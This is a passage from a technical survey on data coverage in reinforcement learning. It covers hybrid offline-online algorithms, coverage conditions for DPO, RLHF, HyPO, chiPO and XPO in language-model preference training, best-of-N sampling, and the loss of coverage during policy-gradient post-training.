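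FQI is one of the algorithms that H₂O can use. The two brackets in the loss show that FQI needs its data to cover the optimal policy and its own greedy policy. If the logged data cover the optimal policy with coefficient C*, the combined data do so with at most 2C*. The potential argument takes care of the greedy policies, because each one adds its own data after it is played. Leaving out factors that depend on the offline algorithm, the average loss over T rounds is at most on the order of

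H·√((C* + C_cov)/T).

In the earlier example where a single lucky reward misled FQI, a learner using H₂O would play the worse action, receive lower rewards and change its estimate.

An offline algorithm whose loss depends only on how well the data cover the policy it chooses would not need the logged half. Amortila and colleagues note that GOLF and GLOW amount to running such an algorithm repeatedly. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning had not studied such algorithms because, on a fixed data set, the algorithms require heavy computation, as pessimistic methods do, and wide coverage, as FQI does.

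Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, show that the best logged data depend on the goal. Their learner starts with N₀ logged episodes and plays N₁ new ones, always choosing the policy with the highest upper confidence bound on its value. If it also has to recommend a final policy, it chooses the one with the highest lower bound. For each policy π, they define a coefficient C(π) that compares the difficulty of estimating two values from the logged data. It is the squared ratio of the expected error for π to the expected error for the logging policy itself. Up to logarithms and factors for the complexity of the problem, the guarantees are

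final loss ≤ 1/√(N₀/C(π*) + N₁) and regret ≤ N₁/√(N₀/C⁻ + N₁),

where C⁻ is the largest C(π) among policies whose loss exceeds a threshold of order 1/√(N₀ + N₁). The final loss depends on coverage of the optimal policy, whereas the regret depends on coverage of all clearly suboptimal ones. This is nearly uniform coverage again, with an exception for policies that are almost optimal.

The difference arises because an optimistic learner keeps trying a policy until the data show that it is worse than the best one. Logged data from an optimal policy contain little information about the alternatives, so the learner still has to try them. Copying the logged policy would avoid the regret, but the learner has no information that this policy is optimal.

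Suppose there are 100,000 logged episodes and 10,000 new ones. The regret bound is about 30% of its value without logged data when C⁻ = 1, about 71% when C⁻ = 10, and more than 99% when C⁻ = 1,000. Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which no algorithm can improve on either guarantee by more than constant or logarithmic factors. An earlier regret bound by Tan and Xu has one coefficient for the state-action pairs that the logged data cover and another for those that the learner explores itself. Huang and colleagues consider their own bound tighter and easier to interpret, since Tan and Xu's two coefficients are hard to determine.

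They test the predictions on small synthetic problems, averaging over 100 runs. One problem has a single step and 100 actions, and another has three steps, five states and ten actions. In both, they compare logged data from an optimal policy and from two suboptimal ones. The optimal policy's data led to the best final policies but also to the highest regret of the three. In the three-step problem, the regret was slightly higher than without any logged data, because the optimistic learner favored actions that were rare in the log, most of which were suboptimal.

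## Coverage by a pretrained language model, 2024 to 2026

Training a language model on feedback is another case in which the learner starts with useful data. Developers first train a model to predict text, then often train it further on human preferences or on rewards such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. At first, the responses that receive feedback come from the pretrained model, so what it can learn depends on what it already tends to write.

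### Whole responses as actions

Theorists usually treat this as a one-step decision. The prompt x is the state, the complete response y is the action, and a language model is a policy π(y|x). The policy has no influence on which prompts occur, so their probabilities cancel. If the training responses come from a reference model π_ref, the density ratio is

π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new model makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the reference model does, the ratio for the response is 1.1^100, or about 13,781. For 200 tokens, it is about 190 million. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so not every response can gain this way, but the uniform coefficient C depends on the largest ratio.

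If every policy is allowed, C is one divided by the smallest probability that π_ref gives any response, as in other one-step problems. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token responses, so C is at least about 10^47. The responses form a tree like the one in Chen and Jiang (2019), with tokens as branches. Useful results therefore have to restrict the policies, average the ratio, or ignore its most extreme values.

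### Learning from preferences offline

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of learning from preferences. In both, the reference model π_ref writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability e^{r(y₁)}/(e^{r(y₁)} + e^{r(y₂)}), where r is an unknown reward. The goal is to find a policy π that maximizes average reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π.

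Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the preferences. It then optimizes the policy on new responses that the policy itself generates during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the new responses. It relies on the fact that the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), so that

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

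The last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can replace the reward with the logarithm and fit the policy directly to the preferences.

Suppose the reward implied by the DPO policy has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from π_ref. If no policy has a density ratio to π_ref above C, Song and colleagues bound the loss by a multiple of C·ε. The factor is C instead of √C because their proof compares a response from the optimal policy with one from the learned policy, and the density ratio of such a pair can reach C².

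The guarantee fails if the data do not cover all responses. Suppose π_ref produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃, and the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂ are both too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy gives each of them e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 10% goes to y₃, which never appears in the data, so the KL divergence is infinite.

Rewards are bounded, so the infinite loss comes from the penalty. A real language model gives every response a positive probability, so y₃ would add only a finite amount to the divergence. If π_ref(y₃) were e^(−200), which is plausible for a response of 100 tokens, that amount would be about 19. The counterexample proves that accuracy on the data does not rule out such a policy, but it does not prove that DPO will always find one.

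RLHF needs less coverage if its reward model has values between −R and R. The learned policy scores at least as high on the RLHF objective as the reference model π_ref, which has a KL penalty of zero, so β·KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R. The reference model therefore has to cover only policies whose KL divergence from it is at most 2R/β. Online sampling is important because this divergence is an average over the learned policy's responses, and a fixed data set cannot be used to detect that the policy has moved to responses outside it.

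A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. If a policy gives one response a probability of 1%, the ratio for that response can be around e^100 while the divergence is only about 1.

Song and colleagues add the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, fits the same preferences as DPO but estimates the KL divergence from newly generated responses, which need no labels. They tested it on summarization with Pythia models of two sizes, training for one pass over the data with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

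| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

PPO, an RLHF method, still had a higher win rate in comparable earlier experiments. In a second test, DPO and HyPO were each used to train the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. Its MT-Bench score barely changed with HyPO (from 8.10 to 8.09) but fell to 7.75 with DPO. The results fit the theory, but the experiments did not vary or measure coverage.

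Missing responses are less of a problem if the reward has a known structure. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reward that is linear in those features. If people prefer the second response to the first, the third must be better still, even if the data never contain it. Starting from equal probabilities, a DPO update that changes the weights by (−1, 1) gives the responses probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%. The second response becomes less likely even though people preferred it in the data, an effect that researchers have often observed with DPO. In this example the model correctly shifts probability to the better third response, but the same effect can occur when a model extrapolates wrongly.

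### A penalty that grows with the ratio

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtain a guarantee that requires coverage of only one comparison policy. They use the average ratio

C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

which is the mean square of the ratio under π_ref, so penalizing it amounts to a chi-squared penalty. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward differences between two responses from π_ref. By the chi-squared version of the change of measure, the reward error of any policy π, relative to π_ref, is at most √C^π·ε. If the learner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest estimated reward minus β·C^π, then

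J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [√C^π·ε + β·C^π] + [√C^π̂·ε − β·C^π̂].

The second bracket is at most ε²/(4β), however poorly the data cover π̂. Setting β = ε/(2√C^π) gives a loss of at most 2√C^π·ε. The penalty therefore provides pessimism without a separate confidence bound. A KL penalty cannot do this in general, because it grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

The practical algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the density ratio. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can have ratios on the order of e^20, or about 485 million. Under χPO's penalty, the ratios are at most on the order of 21.

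An example with one prompt and four responses illustrates the difference. The reference model gives response a₀, with reward ½, half the time. Responses a₁ and a₂ each have probability 1/(2n), and one of them has reward 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and reward 0. In about 13% of data sets with n pairs, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears, and the learner may guess wrongly which is better. If it does, then for n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO chooses the worse of the two 96% of the time and loses about 0.48 compared with a₀, while χPO chooses it 0.5% of the time and loses about 0.003. A larger β reduces DPO's loss to about 0.03 here, but in a more elaborate construction no value of β gives DPO a guarantee comparable to χPO's.

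Huang and colleagues compared the methods on the same summarization task, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three seeds and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

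At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the statistical error. χPO has an advantage when training is long or the penalty is weak.

The best β for the guarantee depends on C^π, which the learner does not know, and a β chosen without knowing C^π gives a bound with C^π in place of √C^π. The bound also contains a factor e^{2R}, where R is the range of the rewards. With R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. It appears because, when R is large, people almost never prefer the worst response to the best one, so comparing the two gives little information about how much their rewards differ.

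Single-policy coverage is also no longer enough if preferences don't come from a reward. People may prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, so a policy must be judged against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that covering the best policy with a ratio of at most 2 is then not enough for any algorithm, even with only two candidate preference models and unlimited data. The data must also cover responses that could beat the learned policy.

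### When the penalty is part of the goal

How much data a learner needs also depends on whether its loss includes the penalty. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step problems in which it does. Small errors in the policy then add little to the loss, as with the regularized rewards studied by Liu and colleagues, and the number of samples can scale as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

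With a KL penalty of weight β, the loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of the estimated reward under some policy between the learned one and the optimal one, π*. An earlier analysis required the data to cover every policy because this intermediate policy is unknown. Zhao and colleagues instead use a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The intermediate policy then gives less weight than π* to the responses with the largest errors, so the mean squared error under it is no greater than under π*, and the data need only cover π*.

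They measure coverage with the reward class. For each prompt and response, they take the largest squared difference between two candidate reward functions there, divided by their mean squared difference on the data. The all-policy coefficient is the maximum of this quantity over all prompts and responses, while the single-policy coefficient, D*², is its average under π*. The number of samples is at most on the order of

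D*²·ln N/(βε),

where N measures the size of the reward class. The lower bound has the same form with the largest density ratio of π*, C*, in place of D*². The two can differ considerably. With one prompt, 100 responses and unrestricted rewards, D*² is 100 when π* equals π_ref, although C* is 1.

With a chi-squared penalty, the number of samples needed is of order ln N/(βε), with no coverage coefficient and no need for pessimism. Coverage still matters, because the penalized optimum stays close to π_ref. To compete with a policy π on reward alone, β has to be about ε/C^π, so that the penalty on π is small. Substituting this value gives C^π·ln N/ε² samples, which does depend on the coverage coefficient.

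In two-action simulations averaged over 100 runs, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size under both penalties. Worse coverage increased the loss under the KL penalty but had no visible effect under the chi-squared penalty.

### Exploring beyond the reference model

Collecting new preferences during training does not by itself make up for poor coverage. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) analyze online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference between them and refits the policy. They construct a problem with only two possible responses, where the reference model produces the better one so rarely that, with constant probability, online DPO never samples it in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01. Every policy it learns during those rounds loses at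 least 1/8.

Their algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus. Each round, it samples one response from the current policy and one from π_ref. It then looks for a policy that fits the preferences while giving low probability to the sampled reference responses. To see why this amounts to optimism, let π be the optimal policy for a reward r, and let V be its average reward minus the KL penalty. Averaging DPO's formula for the reward over responses from π_ref gives

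V − E_ref[r] = −β·E_ref[log(π/π_ref)].

Low probabilities for reference responses therefore correspond to a large predicted gain over the reference model. If the gain is not real, the next preferences help correct the prediction, as in GOLF.

The guarantee depends on coverability, defined over whole responses, instead of coverage by π_ref. In the two-response problem, coverability is at most 2, however rarely π_ref produces the better response. For the class of all possible language models, coverability equals the number of possible responses, so the result is useful only for much smaller classes. In a first experiment, XPO performed as well as other DPO variants while using considerably less preference data.

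In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study learners that can obtain responses only by sampling from a model. When policies are linear in known features, a few rewards can be enough to identify a good policy even if the base model covers it poorly, but the running time must still grow with the coverage coefficient. A learner may know which features a good response has and still need a billion samples to find one. Under further assumptions, exploring token by token makes the running time depend on the ratios for single tokens, which can be far smaller than their product.

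### Average and tail coverage of the base model

For a model that has not yet received any feedback training, the question is whether it produces good responses often enough. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this by the average of one divided by the probability of an optimal response:

response coverage = E_x[1/π(Y*_x|x)], where Y*_x is the set of all optimal responses to x.

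This is the expected number of attempts until the first optimal response, averaged over prompts. It groups equally good responses together. If a correct answer has 1,000 wordings with probability 0.0001 each, the coefficient is 10, but a policy that always uses one of those wordings has a density ratio of 10,000.

The simplest way to use such a model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If the rewards are exact, the probability that none of the N responses is optimal is at most the response coverage divided by N. With a response coverage of 100 and 1,000 responses, that probability is at most 10%.

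Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the tail of the density ratio instead of its average. For a target policy π and a model π̂, the coverage profile is

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = the probability, for responses from π, that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N.

They prove that this tail probability determines, up to constants, how much worse than π best-of-N can do with on the order of N samples. Suppose the ratio is 10 for 99% of π's responses and a billion for the rest. The largest ratio is a billion and the average under π is about 10 million, but Cov_100 is only 0.01. The worst-case and average coefficients are huge because of 1% of the responses, which a learner could give up.

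The tail version also helps explain why training on text prediction can produce a useful starting point. The coverage profile is at most KL(π‖π̂)/ln(N/e), but the KL divergence of whole responses usually grows with their length. If the divergence is 20, the bound falls to 0.1 only when N reaches about e^201. Chen and colleagues show that the profile can be small even when the divergence is infinite. For example, if an event has probability 0.001 and does not occur in 100 observations, maximum likelihood gives it probability zero. The divergence is then infinite, but the uncovered probability is 0.001.

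More generally, a model that gives an observed response less than 1/N of its true probability loses at least ln N in log-likelihood on that example, so a model with many such failures is unlikely to be the best fit. This argument yields coverage bounds that, unlike bounds for the KL divergence, do not depend directly on response length. Part of the error also shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew linearly with response length, but coverage did not. Coverage sometimes worsened during training while the divergence improved, and coverage better predicted success with many samples. However, the result concerns coverage of the training text, so that text must itself contain good responses often enough.

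Best-of-N becomes riskier when a learned model supplies the rewards, because drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a response that the model badly overrates, as well as the chance of finding a good one. A response with probability 3/N appears among N samples about 95% of the time. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, it can overrate this response by ε·√(N/3), because such a rare response contributes little to the average squared error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a lower bound of about 0.17·ε·√N on the loss in such a case. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 for 1,000 samples and 0.17 for 10,000.

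### Losing coverage during training

If the base model almost never succeeds, rewards for success give it nothing to learn from. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by first training models to make a target string more or less likely, and found that the string's initial probability strongly affected later reinforcement learning. Models without coverage, including the unmodified Qwen3-8B base model, failed completely under a sparse reward. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), when only the final outcome is rewarded, improving substantially on the base model can take exponentially many reward queries in the worst case.

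Good initial coverage is not enough either, because training changes the model that generates the samples. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO. They construct a problem in which the base model's response coverage coefficient is at most 6, so a few samples would find an optimal response. But during training, the coefficient grows to the order of exp(1/√ε), up to a constant in the exponent, before the policy comes within ε of the best reward. Training also takes at least that order of steps, even with exact gradients.

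For example, suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 10%, a second has reward 0.9 and probability 70%, and a third has reward 0 and probability 20%. Each response has its own parameter, which changes in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The second response's parameter initially rises more than four times as fast as the best one's. The average reward therefore rises while the probability of the best response falls, and as that response becomes rarer, its parameter rises more slowly.

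A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this collapse, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the optimum. Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and periodically reset its reference to the latest policy. If each penalized problem is solved exactly, the policy after t resets is proportional to π_base(y|x)·exp(tηr(x,y)), where 1/η is the weight of the penalty. Optimal responses never become less likely, and the loss is at most ln(C_base)/(ηt), where C_base is the base model's response coverage. For C_base = 1,000 and η = 1, about 690 resets guarantee a loss of at most about 0.01.

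If each round has small errors, then for most prompts every policy still remains at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response. For policies and rewards linear in fixed features, a simplified PPO with resets needs a number of gradient steps proportional to C_base/ε³, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the scale of the features and rewards. This guarantee does not cover real training, which also changes the features.

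Measured changes in coverage can depend on very few questions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a Qwen model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, sampling 1,024 responses per question. After training on mathematics, the questions that changed between solved and unsolved had success probabilities on the order of 1/1,024. A question with a success probability of 1/1,024 has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, and halving the probability lowers that chance to 39%. If the success probability fell from 10% to 5%, the chance would barely change, although the average number of attempts needed would double.
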